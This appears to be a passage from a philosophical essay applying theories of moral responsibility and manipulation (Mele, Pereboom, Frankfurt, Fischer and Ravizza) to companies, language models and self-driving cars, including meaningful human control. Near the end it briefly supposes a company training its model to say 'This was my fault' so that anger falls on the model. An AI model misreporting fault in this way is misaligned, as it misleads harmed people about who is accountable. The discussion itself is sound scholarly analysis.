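The philosopher Andrew Eshleman objects that the theory lets people off too easily. A man who swindles pensioners might sincerely see himself as a victim of circumstances and think that nobody's anger at him is ever fair. This attitude seems to be one of his faults rather than an excuse. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that he took responsibility for his deliberation as a child and can't withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their defense of the condition might succeed. But their reply doesn't cover someone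 who never accepted responsibility.

Eshleman's objection is more serious for companies and AI systems because their makers can choose how the company or system sees itself. Acme's founders could have made it a rule never to treat a complaint as fair, and developers could train every model to call itself a tool. If accepting responsibility were necessary for having it, these choices would exempt the company and the models from responsibility.

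Mele's account of autonomy, the self-government that he thinks responsibility requires, avoids this problem. He asks whether agents acquired their values in a way that bypassed their capacity to evaluate them, and whether they are now unable to shed those values. The test doesn't depend on how agents see themselves, so the swindler who thinks himself blameless can pass it and still be to blame.

### Ann, Beth and Plum

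In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is an equally talented philosopher, but after years of reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase all competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and fully endorses her new life when she reflects on it.

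Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their pasts. On this view, responsibility depends on a person's past, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however it looks.

Fischer and Ravizza can easily explain the difference. Beth took responsibility for acting from her old way of deliberating, not from the one that the brainwashers installed. But similar examples also support an argument that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. Derk Pereboom's version describes four ways in which a man named Plum might come to murder a woman named White for selfish reasons:

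| Case | How Plum comes to kill White |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists directly produce his decisions from moment to moment |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | People indoctrinated him throughout his childhood, and he reasons selfishly as a result |
| 4 | He grew up normally in a world where determinism is true |

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually propose. He recognizes reasons, can regulate his conduct by moral ones, and doesn't act from an irresistible desire. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists produce his decisions from moment to moment. It seems arbitrary to change this verdict because they did their work thirty years earlier, or because the people who shaped him were teachers rather than neuroscientists. If we treat the cases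 consistently, Plum isn't responsible in the last one either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that, in every case, Plum's action traces back entirely to things beyond his control.

The ownership condition doesn't clearly block this argument, because Pereboom can have the neuroscientists also program Plum to see himself as a source of effects and to accept blame. Fischer and Ravizza would have to say that programming is not an appropriate way to acquire these beliefs. Pereboom would then ask why a normal upbringing is more appropriate if it produces the same beliefs just as inevitably.

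In 2006, Fischer granted that Plum is morally responsible in the first three cases, but said the manipulation kept him from being blameworthy. In a 2017 paper that Gudmunsen quotes, he says instead that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, because the mechanism isn't his own. But if they programmed him at the start of his life, his mechanisms may still be his own, even though someone else designed them. Unlike Beth, Plum had no values at that point for anyone to override.

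Harry Frankfurt denies that responsibility requires the right kind of history. He writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." On his view, if a manipulator gives a person a new character, she is responsible for what she does from it. He argues that everyone is the product of causes beyond their control, and that it makes no difference whether those causes were natural or part of someone's plan.

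Frankfurt's view is consistent, but it implies that Beth is responsible for her new way of life the morning after the brainwashing. Its defenders also have to explain why people care so much about the past. Gary Watson discusses Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Readers who learn that Harris was abused as a child and then held in youth detention centers and adult prisons often become ambivalent about blaming him, although nothing in the story shows that he was unable to respond to reasons. A defender of Frankfurt can say that this history matters as evidence. It makes us suspect that Harris can't see what other people see, and we should withhold blame only if that suspicion is correct.

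### Training as design

A model has no values before its first training, so its developers don't override any. They are more like the neuroscientists who program Plum at the start of his life, or like the goddess Diana in another of Mele's examples. Diana creates a zygote because she knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will do exactly what she wants. Fischer thinks that Ernie's mechanisms are his own, and Frankfurt would hold him responsible too. On either view, being designed doesn't prevent the hospital's model from being responsible for its refusals, though Fischer would still require it to take responsibility for the mechanism that produces them.

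Retraining an existing model is different from training a new one. Suppose a thief copies a model and retrains it to give out patients' addresses. If the original model owned its mechanism, the thief did to it roughly what the dean did to Beth. By the same reasoning, a careless model that developers retrain to be careful would deserve no credit until it had made its new habits its own. We could instead say that retraining creates a new system, which would be like Ernie. We can't tell from the parameters which description is right, and Fischer's account gives a different verdict under each.

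Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, think that design does rule out responsibility. People who argue that robots can't be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or self-reflection, and engineers reply that they can build it in. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that robots could have every such capacity, but argue that they still wouldn't be responsible, because engineers would have built those capacities into them.

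They imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier who becomes a mercenary. After years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, reflects on his goals, and eventually becomes a peace activist. He could shed the values his father gave him. They argue that a robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. One example is a reward function, the score that its learning is meant to increase. Engineers put the objective there and the robot can't shed it, so the objective is compelled in Mele's sense. Mele allows that values can be compelled even when nobody bypassed an existing capacity, as they would be if a devil created an agent with unsheddable values.

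This argument doesn't fully apply to language models. During training, developers use rewards to decide how to change the model's parameters, but the finished model need not want rewards, just as people need not want many descendants even though evolution favored ancestors who had them. Still, the model can't easily shed the dispositions training leaves, since in ordinary use it can't change its own parameters.

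People can't shed their whole outlook either. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compulsion doesn't have to be an agent, so evolution could compel people as engineers compel robots, and a baby's aversion to pain would be an example. The mercenary gave up nearly all his commitments, but presumably because of something he still had, such as his discomfort at killing. The argument therefore needs the further claim that robots can revise much less of their outlook than people can. This may be true of current models, but it isn't true of designed systems by definition.

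Under Mele's test, the method of training also matters. Rewarding a model for refusals bypasses any capacity it has for evaluating them. Training it on explanations of why some refusals are right, as Anthropic did with Claude, is somewhat closer to persuasion. But the developers, not the model, decide whether the explanations are good enough to learn from.

### Can moral agents be designed?

In a thesis chapter on this question, Gudmunsen argues that Hakli and Mäkelä answer the wrong objection when they insist that determinism alone doesn't undermine autonomy. Frankfurt and Fischer agree with Hakli and Mäkelä about determinism, but see no relevant difference between a designed agent and one that came about naturally. Anyone who wants to excuse designed agents has to identify one.

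Gudmunsen draws on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias on an action's causal source, which is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. If a woman travels home because she decided to, her decision is normally the source. Given that decision, she would have got home in many different circumstances, and she wouldn't have gone without it. If a kidnapper was determined to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper is the source.

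This test excuses too many people. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is surely responsible. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that an agent lacks autonomy over an action only if another agent's action is the causal source of that action. The other agent doesn't have to intend the result. Gudmunsen thinks that Diana manipulates Ernie's mother too if she foresees that creating Ernie will also change what his mother does twenty years later.

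Ordinary people pass this test for most of their actions. Other people influence them constantly but are rarely the causal source of what they do, and evolution and chance account for much of the rest. Ernie fails it if Diana arranged everything he would ever do. Gudmunsen thinks that designed systems generally fail too, and that the most promising way to create an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve.

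The test is harder to apply to the hospital's model. It would have released the patient's address if the developers had trained it differently, but also if its training had been the same and the caller had been an ambulance crew. Training may be the source of the model's general habit of protecting patients, while its own assessment of the caller may be the source of this refusal. The developers would then own the habit, and the model would have some claim to the refusal.

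Gudmunsen's test also has an odd consequence. Suppose a model is kind because of years of careful work by its developers, but rude to people who misspell words only because of the random order in which it saw its training examples. On his test, the model could own its rudeness but not its kindness. A child whose parents had worked hard to make her kind, with unusual success, would be in a similar position. We would normally give both her and her parents some credit for her kindness.

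Some critics fault the designers rather than the systems they make. Gudmunsen discusses imagined artificial servants programmed to find their deepest fulfillment in attending to human needs. Chomanski argues that making such servants is manipulative because it leaves them hardly any other life to choose. That may be a good reason not to make them, but if one lied to a guest, we would still need to know which reasons it could recognize and act on before deciding whether it was to blame.

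### Founders and new owners

Acme's founders chose its first aims, much as developers choose what a model will learn to value. Hakli and Mäkelä describe an argument that Mäkelä gave in 2007 against holding groups responsible in their own right. People create a group agent for their own purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also design its decision procedure, so even the group's criticism of its own values starts from an outlook they gave it. The members stay in control, because the group can act only through them. Hakli and Mäkelä note that this last point doesn't apply to robots, which at some stage begin to act without continuous human control.

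The argument is weaker for a company that has outlived its founders. Acme's directors and staff can abandon a commitment that the founders cared about, and because they are part of Acme, Acme itself can shed that value. When the founders wrote the first policies, there was no earlier Acme to override, just as there was no earlier Plum.

Acme can also take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, as it seemed to do when its board accepted that the company had polluted the river. Acme came to this view of itself by appropriate means if the board accepted it because of the investigation's findings. If the board only wanted to calm the public, Acme is more like a model that has learned to apologize.

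In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess treats commitments imposed on a company as external to it, like the effects of brainwashing. Suppose a buyer takes over Acme, dismisses its managers and orders the night shift to pump solvent into the river, against every policy the company has. On this view, Acme isn't morally responsible for the pollution. It would still be legally responsible, but Hess regards that as a separate question, because moral agency depends on what a company is rather than on how the law treats it.

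The comparison holds only when the new commitment violates the old ones. If the buyer had argued for a change and the board had adopted it under Acme's own rules, after weighing the river against the savings, the buyer would have persuaded Acme, as a friend might have persuaded Beth to work longer hours. An imposed policy can also become the company's own. If managers still plan around the pumping five years later, teach it to newcomers and defend it to the villagers, it is hard to see why Acme should be able to blame the former owner.

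On Frankfurt's approach, Acme would be responsible as soon as it acted from its new commitments, so the villagers wouldn't have to wait five years to hold it responsible. Outsiders can apply this approach more easily, because the victims of a policy rarely know how it began. But if the buyer has only taken control of the pumps, Frankfurt's approach doesn't make Acme responsible either, since the company has no new character to act from.

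### Keeping people responsible

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used Fischer and Ravizza's theory for almost the opposite purpose. They proposed that engineers should design machines so that people stay responsible for what the machines do. Their proposal developed the idea of meaningful human control, which came from the debate over autonomous weapons. It was meant to prevent responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be blamed for it.

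Having someone who can press a stop button isn't enough. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a person who has to approve a system's recommendations may not have enough information to tell when one is wrong. Other systems work too quickly for anyone to supervise.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, matches to the two parts of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Tracking corresponds to reasons-responsiveness and requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing corresponds to ownership and requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behavior. The "system" includes more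 than the machine. For a self-driving car, it also includes its operators, the roads, and the laws and institutions that govern traffic.

Veluwenkamp asks what kind of reasons the system should track. A motivating reason is a consideration someone acts on, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative reason. Several writers on meaningful human control define reasons as intentions, plans or anything else that motivates people. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because a manipulated person also acts on her own beliefs and desires. She lacks control because she doesn't respond to the good reasons. A machine that faithfully tracked its user's intentions would carry out her mistakes too.

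### A car, a child and a striped road

Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives an example we can use to test both conditions. Jacinta is going to the supermarket in her self-driving car. To avoid a traffic jam, the car takes a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars. Because of the broken sunlight, the sensors don't detect the child immediately. When they do, the car asks Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits and injures the child.

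The car would presumably have braked in even light. It responds to children in the road in a wide range of situations, but not in striped shade. Tracking may also have failed earlier, when the car took the faster street because Jacinta wanted to arrive quickly. The fact that children play near parks was a normative reason to drive slowly there or to stay on the main road, whether or not she had thought of it.

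Even a car that recognized every reason might not find a single best route. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to settle which option is better, and that the framework has barely addressed such cases. If ten minutes' delay for the passengers and a very small risk to children are hard to compare, the car can't settle the choice by tracking reasons more accurately. Whoever sets the car's priorities has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid the risk, and we might later trace the injury partly to that decision.

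Tracing responsibility to Jacinta is hard if she needed six seconds to take control and the car gave her two, even though she owns the car and was sitting in it. She couldn't have done what the design required of her. Kozlovski makes a similar point about the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. It would not be enough to declare the safety driver or a software engineer responsible after the fact. The person needs suitable training for the role, and the design has to make it possible to do it.

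Suppose instead that an engineer at the manufacturer had seen in tests that striped light delays detection, and had decided that handing control to the passenger was a good enough remedy. The injury would then trace to her, because she understood what the car could and couldn't do and it was her job to decide what happened in such conditions.

If tracing is a form of ownership, the engineer in effect takes responsibility for the machine's mechanism as people normally do for their own deliberation. She sees the car's conduct as an effect of her choices, accepts that the child's parents can fairly blame her for it, and bases both beliefs on knowledge of how the car works. An executive who signed a form accepting responsibility for every car, without knowing about the shadows, would not meet the knowledge requirement.

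But taking responsibility for a machine isn't sufficient for blame. If a passer-by who understood the car perfectly announced that she took responsibility for whatever it did, she still wouldn't be to blame for the injury, because she had no influence over the car. Taking responsibility doesn't seem necessary either. If the engineer knew about the shadows and sincerely thought the car's behavior was no concern of hers, Eshleman's objection would apply to her as it does to the swindler. Her power to understand and change the car matters more than whether she has accepted responsibility for it. Accepting responsibility is still useful, because a person who expects to answer for the car has more reason to test it in the shade.

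Veluwenkamp raises a problem for using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning the same for everyone. On such a theory, the child's safety gives Jacinta, the engineer and a stranger on another continent the same reason to want the car to stop, so tracking that reason can't connect the car to one of them rather than another. Veluwenkamp concludes that if tracking is to play an important part in assigning responsibility, the framework has to assume that reasons are agent-relative, so that different people can have different ones.

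This is awkward for a framework that engineers are supposed to be able to use whatever their moral theory. One possible solution is to use tracking only to establish whether the car responds to good reasons, and tracing alone to establish who is responsible for it. The engineer would then differ from the stranger because she designed the handover, even if they have exactly the same reason to care about the child.

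### When nobody could have known

The case is hardest if careful testing had revealed nothing about striped shade. Nobody knew the car had this weakness, so tracing seems to fail. Zoë Porter thinks that people are still responsible, because they delegated the driving. On her account, an outcome can be attributable to someone, and so be a basis for judging them morally, even if they aren't to blame for it. The injury is attributable both to Jacinta, who delegated on the ground, and to the people who designed the car, set its limits and approved it for this purpose. They are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the car didn't morally justify the risk.

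This moves the moral question to a time when people did have control. The doctor who skipped the patient's chart was also to blame for an earlier choice. But Porter's account is stricter, because people can be to blame without negligence if they imposed a risk on children to make a trip to the supermarket slightly quicker. If the cars greatly reduced injuries overall, the same decision might have been justified, and the injury would then be attributable to people who weren't to blame for it.

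Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are less optimistic about fully autonomous systems. In many cases, they want a person to make the decision, with an explanation of the reasons behind the system's recommendation. In their example, a hiring system ranks a Black woman last, and a manager has to decide whether to follow it. If the manager can see what the ranking is based on, he can be to blame for accepting it. This is a good solution for hiring, where he can take an afternoon to decide, but it would not help Jacinta, who had two seconds.

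The family also needs more than someone to blame. Veluwenkamp mentions a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that users of self-driving cars are collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Such a scheme could pay for the child's treatment even if no individual had done anything wrong.

### Sharing the responsibility

The system could still be responsible as well. A maker and what it makes could both be fully to blame, like people who push a boulder off a cliff together. Frankfurt and Fischer can hold Ernie responsible for what he does and also hold Diana responsible for arranging it. Deery and Nahmias allow an agent to share responsibility when two causes have equally strong connections to an action, though they think this is rare. If determinism is true, Pereboom would blame neither Ernie nor Diana in the sense he cares about.

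Responsibility might be divided as it is between a hospital receptionist and her manager. If the receptionist gives a patient's address to the patient's ex-husband after a colleague has told her who he is, she is to blame. If the manager never trained her to check callers, he is to blame for that. Neither person's fault excuses the other's. If a language model took her place, the developers would be responsible for its tendencies, and the hospital for giving it access to addresses. The model would be responsible for releasing the address only if it could recognize the danger, act on it, and count as the owner of the mechanism it acted from. Zoë Porter thinks that current systems don't qualify as moral agents. She allows that future ones might act out of real concern for others, and could then share a small part of the responsibility with the people who delegated to them.

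Makers would have an incentive to exaggerate the system's part. A company could train its model to say "This was my fault" whenever something went wrong, hoping the patient would be angry with the model instead of the company. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, accepting blame because of such training wouldn't make the model responsible. Even if the model were responsible on other grounds, that wouldn't reduce the company's responsibility.

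*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) raises the further possibility that people and robots together might form a single agent that could be responsible. Acme and its plant system are a natural candidate. If the plant system shuts down a line as part of the way Acme works, the shutdown is Acme's action, just as an order from the plant manager would be. The tracing condition then applies to Acme itself. If nobody on its staff understands what the plant system would do about a leak, Acme can't take responsibility for that part of its mechanism on the basis of evidence, but its ignorance doesn't excuse it if it could easily have found out.
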